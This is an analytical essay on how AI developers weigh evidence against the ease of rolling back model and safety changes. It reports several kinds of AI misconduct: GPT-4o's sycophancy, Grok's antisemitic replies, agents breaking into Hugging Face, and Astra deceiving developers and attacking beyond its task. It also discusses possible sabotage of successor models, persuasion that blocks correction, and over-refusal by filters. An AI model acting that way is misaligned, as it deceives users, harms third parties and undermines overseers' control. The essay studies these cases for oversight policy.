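In spring 2025, OpenAI had several candidate improvements to GPT-4o, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI often tests such adjustments separately, combines them into one model and evaluates the combination. One adjustment added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training would favour answers like those people had rated well. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

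OpenAI's new model did well in its tests, but some expert testers found it "slightly off". OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company hadn't specifically asked the testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company released the model because of its good test results, and later said this was the wrong call.

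The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Staff then watched usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI made the prompt edit within hours, so it can't have had much evidence for it. A rule requiring weeks of testing for every prompt edit would have left people with the flattering model for longer, which is a good argument for requiring little evidence when a change is easy to undo.

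At this scale, an update can still harm many people in five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update seriously harmed one in a million of them, it harmed 500 people. In user reports collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication and insisted that another was a divine messenger. These reports don't show how many people acted on what they read, but the rollback did not undo any harm to those who already had.

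Georgetown Law also asks whether OpenAI told the people who received such answers that the model was at fault. A warning might have reduced the remaining harm by persuading some of them to restart their medication.

### Why more of the same evidence would not have helped

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting that the model was too eager to please, because it measured whether people were pleased. OpenAI had also trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used such ratings to help evaluate it.

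Suppose 80% of good updates win a test of this kind, and so do 90% of flattering ones. A win then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so it makes the update slightly less likely to be good. If the update starts with a 50% chance of being good, ten independent wins would reduce that to about 24%. Nobody doubted that people liked the model, so running the test on ten times as many users would only have confirmed this more precisely.

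The testers' unease was vaguer, but it was evidence about what mattered, which was whether the update was good or just flattering. Suppose testers feel that something is off with 60% of flattering updates and 20% of good ones. Their doubts would then cut the odds that the update is good to a third of what they were, lowering a developer's confidence from 80% to 57%.

This may not have been enough reason to stop the launch. In the earlier worked example, the threshold for a change that the developer can remove within two weeks was only 17%, and OpenAI removed this update in less than a week. The graded version of the proposal could easily have allowed the update. It would have blocked the launch only if OpenAI had expected a bad update to do enough lasting harm in its first few days to raise the threshold to, say, 60%.

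A better test would have used prompts where a good answer disappoints the user, such as a request to praise a hopeless business plan or an announcement that the user has stopped taking their pills. A flattering model should fail such a test often and a good one rarely, so even a few hundred prompts could provide better evidence than another million ratings. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made their work part of the launch process.

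### What OpenAI promised

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B results looked good. Under that policy, OpenAI should have blocked the April launch. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, occasionally run a trial phase with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

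Outsiders can check whether OpenAI publishes release notes, but they can't easily check whether a tester's doubts have ever stopped a launch, because the public doesn't see cancelled launches. In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them, so outsiders couldn't know whether the company had carried them out. The promises also didn't fit the company's recent direction. According to the same brief, the Financial Times had reported two weeks before the update that OpenAI was substantially cutting the time and resources it spent on safety testing.

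Sycophancy was a problem across the industry before and after April 2025. The rollback returned users to the previous GPT-4o, with whatever milder tendency to flatter it already had.

### Two bad prompts at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs an account on the social network X that replies to people's posts using its chatbot, Grok. On May 14, 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat reproduced in full, was that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning and had got around the company's code review.

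xAI did not say when it noticed. The replies stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but the company ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had given the same explanation, an unauthorised change to the prompt, for an incident in February.

No evidence threshold would have prevented this, because nobody was asking for evidence. A prompt is easy to edit, so it can be repaired quickly, but one employee can also change it before anyone else has looked. A developer that relies on rollback therefore needs a check that staff can't bypass. xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. It also promised to publish Grok's prompts and have a team monitor its answers around the clock.

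Less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to other code feeding the account accidentally restored old instructions. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff saw the replies on the morning of July 8 and began experimenting to find which lines were responsible, and the company switched off the account's replies that afternoon, 16 hours after the update. xAI's head of legal affairs called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" in a letter to lawmakers obtained by Jewish Insider.

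Grok kept posting for at least three hours while staff looked for the cause. A developer has to identify the faulty change before undoing it, but can switch a system off without knowing what went wrong, and xAI could have done so that morning.

The promises from May didn't help much either. The round-the-clock team apparently missed a change that went live late at night until the next morning. Publishing the prompts couldn't have alerted the public, because the offending line doesn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, as the programmer Willison (2025) noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI had also recently made a separate change telling Grok to assume that some media information was biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on that change the same day, and anyone outside the company might reasonably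 have blamed it for the outburst.

### Weeks of worse answers from Claude

Anthropic's faults did less obvious damage and lasted much longer. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three that the company introduced in August 2025, all in the software that runs its models. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. From August 25, a misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. At about the same time, engineers rewrote the code that chooses each word and removed a workaround from December 2024, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which sometimes discarded the most probable word.

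Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs also had different symptoms, so users' complaints seemed to contradict each other. In *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanks users whose detailed reports helped it isolate two of the bugs.

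Anthropic finds faults much faster when they produce error messages, because software can count failed requests, but a person has to judge whether an answer is worse than it should be. On December 14, 2025, another routing mistake caused Anthropic's network to drop requests to several models, and *Elevated errors across many models* (Anthropic, 2025) records that service recovered 78 minutes after the trouble began. When about a tenth of requests failed on June 16, 2026, staff were investigating within six minutes, according to *Elevated errors across many models* (Anthropic, 2026).

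After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on live systems. One commenter, Mike Hearn, was more struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes his complaint that the company's answer was simply to rely more on evaluations. For a bug in the code that picks words, a unit test might well take less effort and give stronger evidence.

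Six months later, evaluations again failed to reveal what users were complaining about, this time in Claude Code. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, the change made results slightly worse and waits much shorter. Those tests may have been accurate, but measuring speed and accuracy could not have settled which one users cared about more. Many turned out to prefer the better results, and Anthropic restored the old default after 34 days.

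Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find the bug that caused Claude Code to lose its earlier reasoning. One of them changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, so staff didn't see it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic later reran its automated code review on the faulty change. Its newer model, Opus 4.7, found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Some faults of this kind may therefore become easier to catch before release.

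This table compares how long each fault lasted, counting from the moment it went live.

| Fault | Noticed or explained | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | About 3 days | About 5 days |
| Grok prompt, May 2025 | Not disclosed | Apparently the same day |
| Grok prompt, July 2025 | 13 hours at most | Switched off after 16 hours |
| Claude routing, August 2025 | Up to 30 days | 30 days, and 44 on all platforms |
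| Claude stray characters, August 2025 | Up to 8 days | 8 days |
| Claude word choice, August 2025 | Up to 10 days for the first model | 10 to 18 days, depending on the model |
| Claude Code reasoning default, March 2026 | Complaints began soon after release | 34 days |
| Claude Code lost reasoning, March 2026 | Over a week to find the cause | 15 days |
| Claude Code word limit, April 2026 | Up to 4 days | 4 days |

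The Claude Code faults also made users trust Anthropic somewhat less. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) complains that users assumed for seven weeks that the problem was their own, and that developers need information during an incident, not several weeks later. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full, and it reset every subscriber's usage limits. The reset is reasonable compensation for a subscription, but it doesn't give back the time people spent looking for mistakes in their own code.

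A developer that wants to launch a change with little evidence because it can roll the change back should first show that it would notice a fault. It could test this by introducing one on purpose. OpenAI, for example, could train a version of a model to flatter users and monitor it in the usual way alongside the normal version. If the monitoring can't distinguish the two, the low evidence threshold for easily reversed changes doesn't apply to that kind of fault, however fast the rollback is.

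### Small changes that add up

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. Claude Code's word limit also caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Testing changes one at a time can't reveal faults like these, and testing every combination is impractical, since ten changes can form 1,013 combinations of two or more. A developer can test the finished package, as OpenAI did, but this helps only if the tests can detect the fault. Anthropic found the cause by ablation, which means removing one line of the prompt at a time and measuring the effect.

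Harm can also build up without any interaction. Suppose each of ten updates makes a model 1% worse at some task, and the developer's test can't detect a drop smaller than 2%. Every update passes when the developer compares it with the one before, yet the model ends up nearly 10% worse. Had the developer compared each update with the version from before the series, it would have detected the decline at the third update.

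A series of changes is often harder to undo than any single change in it. If a developer discovers in June that a January update was a mistake, later updates may already depend on it. Going back to the December version would also remove six months of improvements, some of them security fixes. Judging each change separately also gives people a reason to split a big change into small ones. A team might let an agent read a company's email, then draft replies, then send them without approval, and describe each permission as one it could revoke in a minute.

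These are good reasons to match the evidence to how hard the whole series of changes would be to undo. But if a product changes every week, the series never ends. If the evidence required for each prompt edit depended on how hard it would be to undo that edit and all the earlier ones, the developer would soon need strong evidence to correct a spelling mistake.

A sensible compromise is to keep the low evidence threshold for individual changes and regularly compare the current system with a fixed earlier version. The developer would require stronger evidence when the total difference exceeds a preset limit, and also before deleting the earlier version or letting it become unusable, since it could not reverse the accumulated changes after that.

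### How a staged rollout works

OpenAI went from a small test to all its users in two days. A slower rollout might give an update to 1% of users, then 5%, then 25%, then everyone, with a soak period of several days at each stage to let problems appear. Users get the new version in random order, as in an A/B test. A stopping rule, written beforehand, specifies what would end the rollout, such as 20% more complaints in the group with the new version. With automatic rollback, the software applies the rule and moves everyone back to the old version without waiting for an engineer. This requires the old version to still be running or ready to start.

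The developer also has to decide how often to check. Suppose the rule stops the rollout if the difference between the groups is one that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. If the new version is exactly as good as the old one, the risk of a false alarm is 5% with a single check and about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks. Using a limit of roughly 1% at each of the ten checks brings the overall risk back to 5%, but real faults then take longer to detect. When only 1% of users have the update, a false alarm does little harm, so the 5% limit will often be the better choice.

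Releasing an update to a small share of users first can prevent most of the harm. When ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, a one percent release would have reached 5 million people. If a fault seriously injured one user in a million, and OpenAI caught it at that stage, it would have injured five people instead of 500.

A staged rollout works only if someone is measuring the right thing. Anthropic's routing fault was in effect an accidental staged rollout. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for 24 days, longer than most soak periods, and nobody identified it. Then a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers raised the share to a peak of 16%. Complaints jumped, but the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's change. In April 2026, Anthropic promised soak periods, gradual rollouts and a broader set of evaluations for any change that might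 make Claude Code less intelligent. Without the broader evaluations, soak periods and gradual rollouts might only have delayed the same faults.

### Harms that a staged rollout misses

Some harms are too rare to show up reliably in a small group. Suppose an updated system gives one dangerous answer per million conversations on average. A rollout stage with 500,000 conversations has only a 39% chance of containing at least one. With 3 million the chance is 95%, but a single dangerous answer doesn't prove that the update caused it. If the old version gave such answers half as often, the developer would need roughly 25 million conversations to tell the two versions apart reliably, and a way to spot the dangerous answers.

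A two-week soak period also can't reveal a harm that takes three months to develop, such as a user's gradual withdrawal from friends. The developer could leave a random 1% of users on the old version for half a year after everyone else has moved. This wouldn't protect the other 99%, but comparing the two groups might reveal a slow harm. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in April 2025 and hadn't accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

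Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, though, and some people stay attached to a flattering model for as long as it is available, as the campaign to save GPT-4o suggests. When users like a fault, a stopping rule based on ratings has the opposite of its intended effect. It would widen the rollout of a sycophantic update because ratings rose, and might automatically roll back a more honest successor because they fell.

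The developer needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on whether users are pleased, such as how often the model corrects someone who is plainly wrong. The developer can also let an experienced tester halt a rollout on a hunch. Some hunches will be wrong and delay good updates, but the developer can resume a halted rollout the following week.

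## How developers decide whether to train and release frontier models

A staged rollout works well when small-scale mistakes are tolerable. It offers little protection if one person in the first 1% of users could do enormous damage. Companies therefore have separate policies for their most capable models, known as frontier models, and in some of these they consider whether anyone could undo the harm.

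### Harm that nobody could remedy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for the dangers the company tracks most closely. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, not already possible without frontier AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A danger meets the last criterion if people would feel the severe harm immediately, or if the harm would be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

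This criterion applies to the harm a model could do, whereas the proposal applies to the change that puts the model into use. OpenAI could switch off a hosted model within minutes, but that wouldn't stop an epidemic the model had already helped someone start. The criterion covers dangers where a quick shutdown would prevent little of the harm.

According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI prioritizes preparing in advance for risks that meet its criteria. The three kinds of capability that qualify are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An earlier version of the framework also covered persuasion, but OpenAI decided that it didn't meet the new criteria. OpenAI now handles that risk in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating misuse.

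Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepts in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a company can reasonably leave out of its framework harms that people could deal with after they start. But Mowshowitz argues that persuasion might prevent people from correcting it. A sufficiently persuasive model could convince people not to stop it, or that it wasn't especially persuasive, so they might never realise that anything needed correcting.

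The nearest real case is users' campaign to keep GPT-4o, which is much milder. A far more persuasive model might persuade OpenAI's own staff to keep it. OpenAI could cover this danger by also asking whether a harm would make people less able or less willing to correct that harm.

Mowshowitz also worries that OpenAI could detect self-improvement too late. One of OpenAI's tests for "Critical", its highest danger level, is whether a model has sped up AI progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months. At that rate, a new generation of models might arrive every four weeks, so at least three could appear before OpenAI recognised that the first was Critical. OpenAI also has an earlier warning sign, a superhuman research agent, so it wouldn't have to rely on the slower test.

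In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new document brings back manipulation as a risk, but the company expects to address it mainly by monitoring models after release and to rely less on testing beforehand. Monitoring may be adequate for an ordinary influence campaign, which outsiders can notice and expose, but it doesn't address Mowshowitz's fear of manipulation that would stop people from acting on what the monitoring found. Google DeepMind took a different approach in September 2025 by adding harmful manipulation to the capabilities its safety framework covers.

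### Sabotage that nobody notices

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, discusses another kind of irreversibility. An AI system that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets might carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For instance, a model used inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successor, or with the evidence about whether the successor is safe. Anthropic recommends that frontier developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage.

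Anthropic notes in passing that "irreversible" sabotage would generally mean unnoticed sabotage. Suppose a model hides a flaw in the code that trains its successor. If engineers find the flaw the next day, they can delete it and restart training. If they find it two years later, the successor may have helped build several more models and gained access to thousands of companies' systems. Whether the same act of sabotage is reversible can therefore depend on how quickly it is found.

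Anthropic doesn't attach a probability to "a strong argument", but it expects the evidence for one to change as models improve. At first, a developer might only need to show that its model is incapable of serious sabotage. Later it would need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive. Once AI systems can do most of a company's research, Anthropic wants "very high evidentiary standards", because the systems under suspicion may have produced much of the evidence.

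These are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet the one on sabotage but doesn't guarantee it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes an unconditional commitment to pause in the company's original policy, which Anthropic no longer makes. It promises to publish a risk report on its own models every three to six months. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff could therefore use the model for weeks before outsiders saw the argument that it was safe.

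Other companies also base their strictest rules on capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if "capabilities of concern" emerge before a developer has suitable protections. Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels. In September 2025, it extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

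The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, counts difficulty of reversal among the features that can make a risk systemic. It also allows lighter testing of a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been fully assessed. To qualify, the developer must have no reason to foresee a materially different danger, and the new model must not score higher on tests of dangerous capabilities or have any known difference likely to raise the risk, such as a greater tendency to deceive. This last condition matters because a new version can be more likely to hack without permission even if it is no better at hacking than the old one.

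### What Astra had to show

OpenAI first had to apply its rules for Critical models in August 2026. In July, some of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking test. OpenAI then tested Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

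Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release, and development must halt until the company has specified them. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that fell short of its new security controls, and began monitoring the model wherever it worked as an agent, without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks.

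On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended and respond to human oversight.

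Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing development means taking as long as necessary to meet a reasonable safety standard. Her view resembles the earlier advice to wait when a small trial can soon provide useful evidence.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. The same announcement included test results for Astra but didn't specify how much evidence of alignment OpenAI had required for the run itself, so outsiders can't tell what would have made the company wait longer.

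By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. In one expert assessment, the model broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another test, it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. These results were reasons for stricter safeguards, so the case for release depended on how well those safeguards worked.

To assess the risk of misuse, OpenAI measured how often Astra refused hacking requests designed to get around its safety training. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker making ten independent attempts would still have about a 59% chance of getting past its refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts for abuse, and it can act against persistent attackers because it hosts the model.

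To test whether Astra would attack on its own initiative, OpenAI recreated the situation behind the Hugging Face break-in. It gave Astra and Sol very hard hacking tasks and planted opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

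As in Kaur's calculations, a clean record is weaker evidence against rarer misbehaviour. Suppose a safe model never attacks and the tests are independent. If a dangerous model attacks 56% of the time, five clean tests raise the odds that a model is safe about 60-fold. If it attacks once in 1,000 tests, 500 clean tests raise the odds by a factor of about 1.6. OpenAI's evidence that Astra was better than Sol was therefore stronger than its evidence that Astra would hardly ever attack.

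OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). More than three weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, a finding quoted in Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026). For example, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

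The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in real use. But Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, found the behaviour concerning because Astra also attacked targets that it described as real. OpenAI and the institute used different tests, and both sets of results could be accurate, because a model can become better at respecting one kind of boundary while becoming more likely to cross another. If the institute's results had arrived before September 3, OpenAI would have had good reason to run more tests of its own.

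### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than previous models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do while pursuing a task.

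OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 through its own service and withdrawn it if anything went wrong, but having another version already on sale made it easier to refuse. Suppose OpenAI expected to have a better version in six weeks, and a bad release would lose 20 units before OpenAI could withdraw it. If a good release would gain 1 unit a week over the existing model, or 6 in total, the evidence threshold is 20/26, or 77%. If customers had nothing comparable and a good release would gain 5 units a week, or 30 in total, the threshold would be only 20/50, or 40%. A small improvement therefore needs stronger evidence than a large one with the same potential loss.

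Cancelling the release was also easy to reverse, because OpenAI kept the underlying model and plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on it. The decision still had commercial drawbacks. It came just before OpenAI's annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson credits OpenAI with the right decision, but thinks it negligent to leave such decisions to companies with strong financial reasons to release. This is the problem described earlier, in which a developer sets its own threshold.

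### Before anyone outside can use the model

The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can do harm before its developer releases it. A company trains and tests a model on its own computers, often with tools that let the model run code. If the controls around the model fail, it may reach other people's systems. Employees may also use a new model for months before release, during which it may have access to the company's code, security systems and plans for later models.

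A company can switch off a model as long as the weights stay on its servers. If the model helped someone steal the weights, or copied them elsewhere itself, the company could no longer shut down every copy, just as a developer can't after publishing weights. Any rule about reversibility therefore has to account for whether the model could make the company's decision irreversible.

OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before staff use a model like Astra internally, and a bad result blocks that use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an organised argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI treats safety cases as a long-term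 goal because each new level of capability can bring previously unseen behaviour.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, separates the safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company's systems can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, but someone must first decide to give that instruction. OpenAI described a procedure in August under which an alert should go out within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they should pause the work. If the whole process took an hour, the 35-second stop would account for about 1% of the delay.

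The pause rule fits the proposal well. An unexplained alert is enough to stop a job because staff can restart it the same afternoon. Letting the job continue could do permanent damage, so whoever wants to keep it running bears the burden of proof.

Anthropic announced a longer delay on November 30. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. He said no incident had prompted the delay, so Anthropic was acting on what a model might do before it could test that model. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

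Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. That suggests the delay gives the rest of the world little extra time to prepare. It could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix weaknesses that would be harder to fix once the model exists, such as poor protection for its weights.

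As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, where unnoticed sabotage could spread to later models. But a waiting period doesn't set an evidence threshold. The wait will only delay the risk unless Anthropic tests the model during that time and is prepared to extend the wait after a bad result.

Better tests would make any of these gates more useful. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, observation of models during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that each has shortcomings. Fixed tests can compare a model with its predecessor, as the company did with Astra and Sol, but they cover only problems that people have thought of.

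### Capability, severity and reversibility

OpenAI could have withdrawn access to Sol, Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra equally quickly, so that can't explain why it treated them differently. Astra needed stricter safeguards than Sol because it was more capable; Sol had reached only the High level in cybersecurity. But OpenAI released Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved in tests, not because of its capability.

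A rule based only on how fast OpenAI could restore the old version would have served it badly. When most of the damage would be immediate and permanent, as in the earlier example where all the harm fell in the first week, fast withdrawal hardly lowers the evidence threshold. In such cases, a developer should require strong evidence even if it can switch the model off in 35 seconds.

Capability and severity therefore predict these gates better than the ease of rollback does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* supports this, since the company judges the risk that remains after safeguards by the scale and probability of harm. But reversibility had already influenced which capabilities OpenAI would measure. The company tracks hacking and biology partly because their worst harms would be immediate or permanent, and it left out persuasion because it expected that people could correct the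 harm. If Mowshowitz is right about persuasion, OpenAI misjudged reversibility and so left its main framework without a gate for a danger that needed one.

How easily a developer can withdraw a model matters more when the release options differ in this respect. OpenAI could rely on refusals, filters and monitoring to release Astra as a hosted service. Those safeguards would not have justified publishing Astra's weights, because anyone with the weights could train away the refusals and run the model without the filters or monitoring. OpenAI had to test gpt-oss without its refusals for the same reason.

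## Loosening and tightening safety defaults

A developer that hosts its own model can loosen or tighten a safety filter in minutes and reverse the change just as fast. A rule based only on ease of rollback would therefore require the same evidence for either change. American drug label rules instead make it easier to strengthen a warning than to weaken it.

### One threshold for both directions

The usual argument for treating loosening and tightening differently is that the mistakes have different consequences. If a filter is too loose for a month, someone may use the model to plan an attack, and restoring the filter won't undo the attack. Most people affected by a month of overly strict filtering can rephrase a refused request, use another tool or try again later.

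Suppose that over the next three months, a safety filter's loose setting would allow 10 units of useful work that its strict setting blocks. If a suspected danger is real, the loose setting would also cause 100 units of permanent harm. The loose setting is better only if the danger is less than 10% likely to be real. The developer should therefore tighten the filter once it thinks the chance is above 10%, and loosen it only when it is more than 90% sure there is no danger.

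Both figures come from a single threshold that stays the same whichever setting is on today, so the difference between them isn't a double standard. The asymmetry depends entirely on the stakes. If the blocked work were worth 60 units, the threshold would be 60%, and the developer would need stronger evidence to tighten the filter than to loosen it.

### What refusals cost

Refusals, like delays to a safety measure, can do permanent harm. If a hospital's security staff can't get help finding a flaw in their network, attackers may find it first. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work of this kind, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

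Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1.5% of test requests related to advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that a version for vetted professionals answered 95%. Not all of Sol's refusals were mistakes, because an attacker could have sent the same requests. OpenAI also offered vetted defenders Sol without its separate cybersecurity filters, but that version answered only 2%. Most of the refusals therefore seem to come from the model's training, which is harder to change than a filter.

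Users notice refusals and complain about them, but nobody can count the security flaws that defenders would have found or the research that scientists would have finished. A developer that relies on complaints might value the blocked work in the example at 2 units instead of 10. Its threshold would then fall from 10% to 2%, and the developer would keep the filter too strict.

### Stronger protections without proof of danger

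In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used before. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required ASL-3 if a model had reached a danger threshold, or if the company hadn't yet established that the model was far enough below one. This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted weaker protections. Anthropic had been able to rule out the need for ASL-3 with its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

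Some of the new protections were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. Anthropic designed them to block help with the long series of steps needed to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, rather than isolated facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. It also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Waiting for proof would have been especially risky here, because no later security measure can bring back stolen weights.

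Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Automated attempts to get around the model's safeguards succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The refusal rate in a sample of ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Taken at face value, that is 3,800 extra refusals per million ordinary conversations. If only one conversation in a million is a real attack, almost all the extra refusals are mistakes. At that rate, the classifiers are still worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about 4,700 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. That ratio is easy to believe for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but absurd for an insulting poem.

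### Starting strict and loosening later

Anthropic used much broader classifiers when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It blocked almost all biology questions to avoid delaying the whole model by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When a classifier flagged a question, a less capable Claude model answered instead, so a wrongly flagged question usually got a worse answer rather than none. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch.

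Some of the mistakes were hard to defend. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* found that asking "What is protein?" triggered the switch. An immunologist quoted in *It blocked us at 'hello'* complained that the model treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

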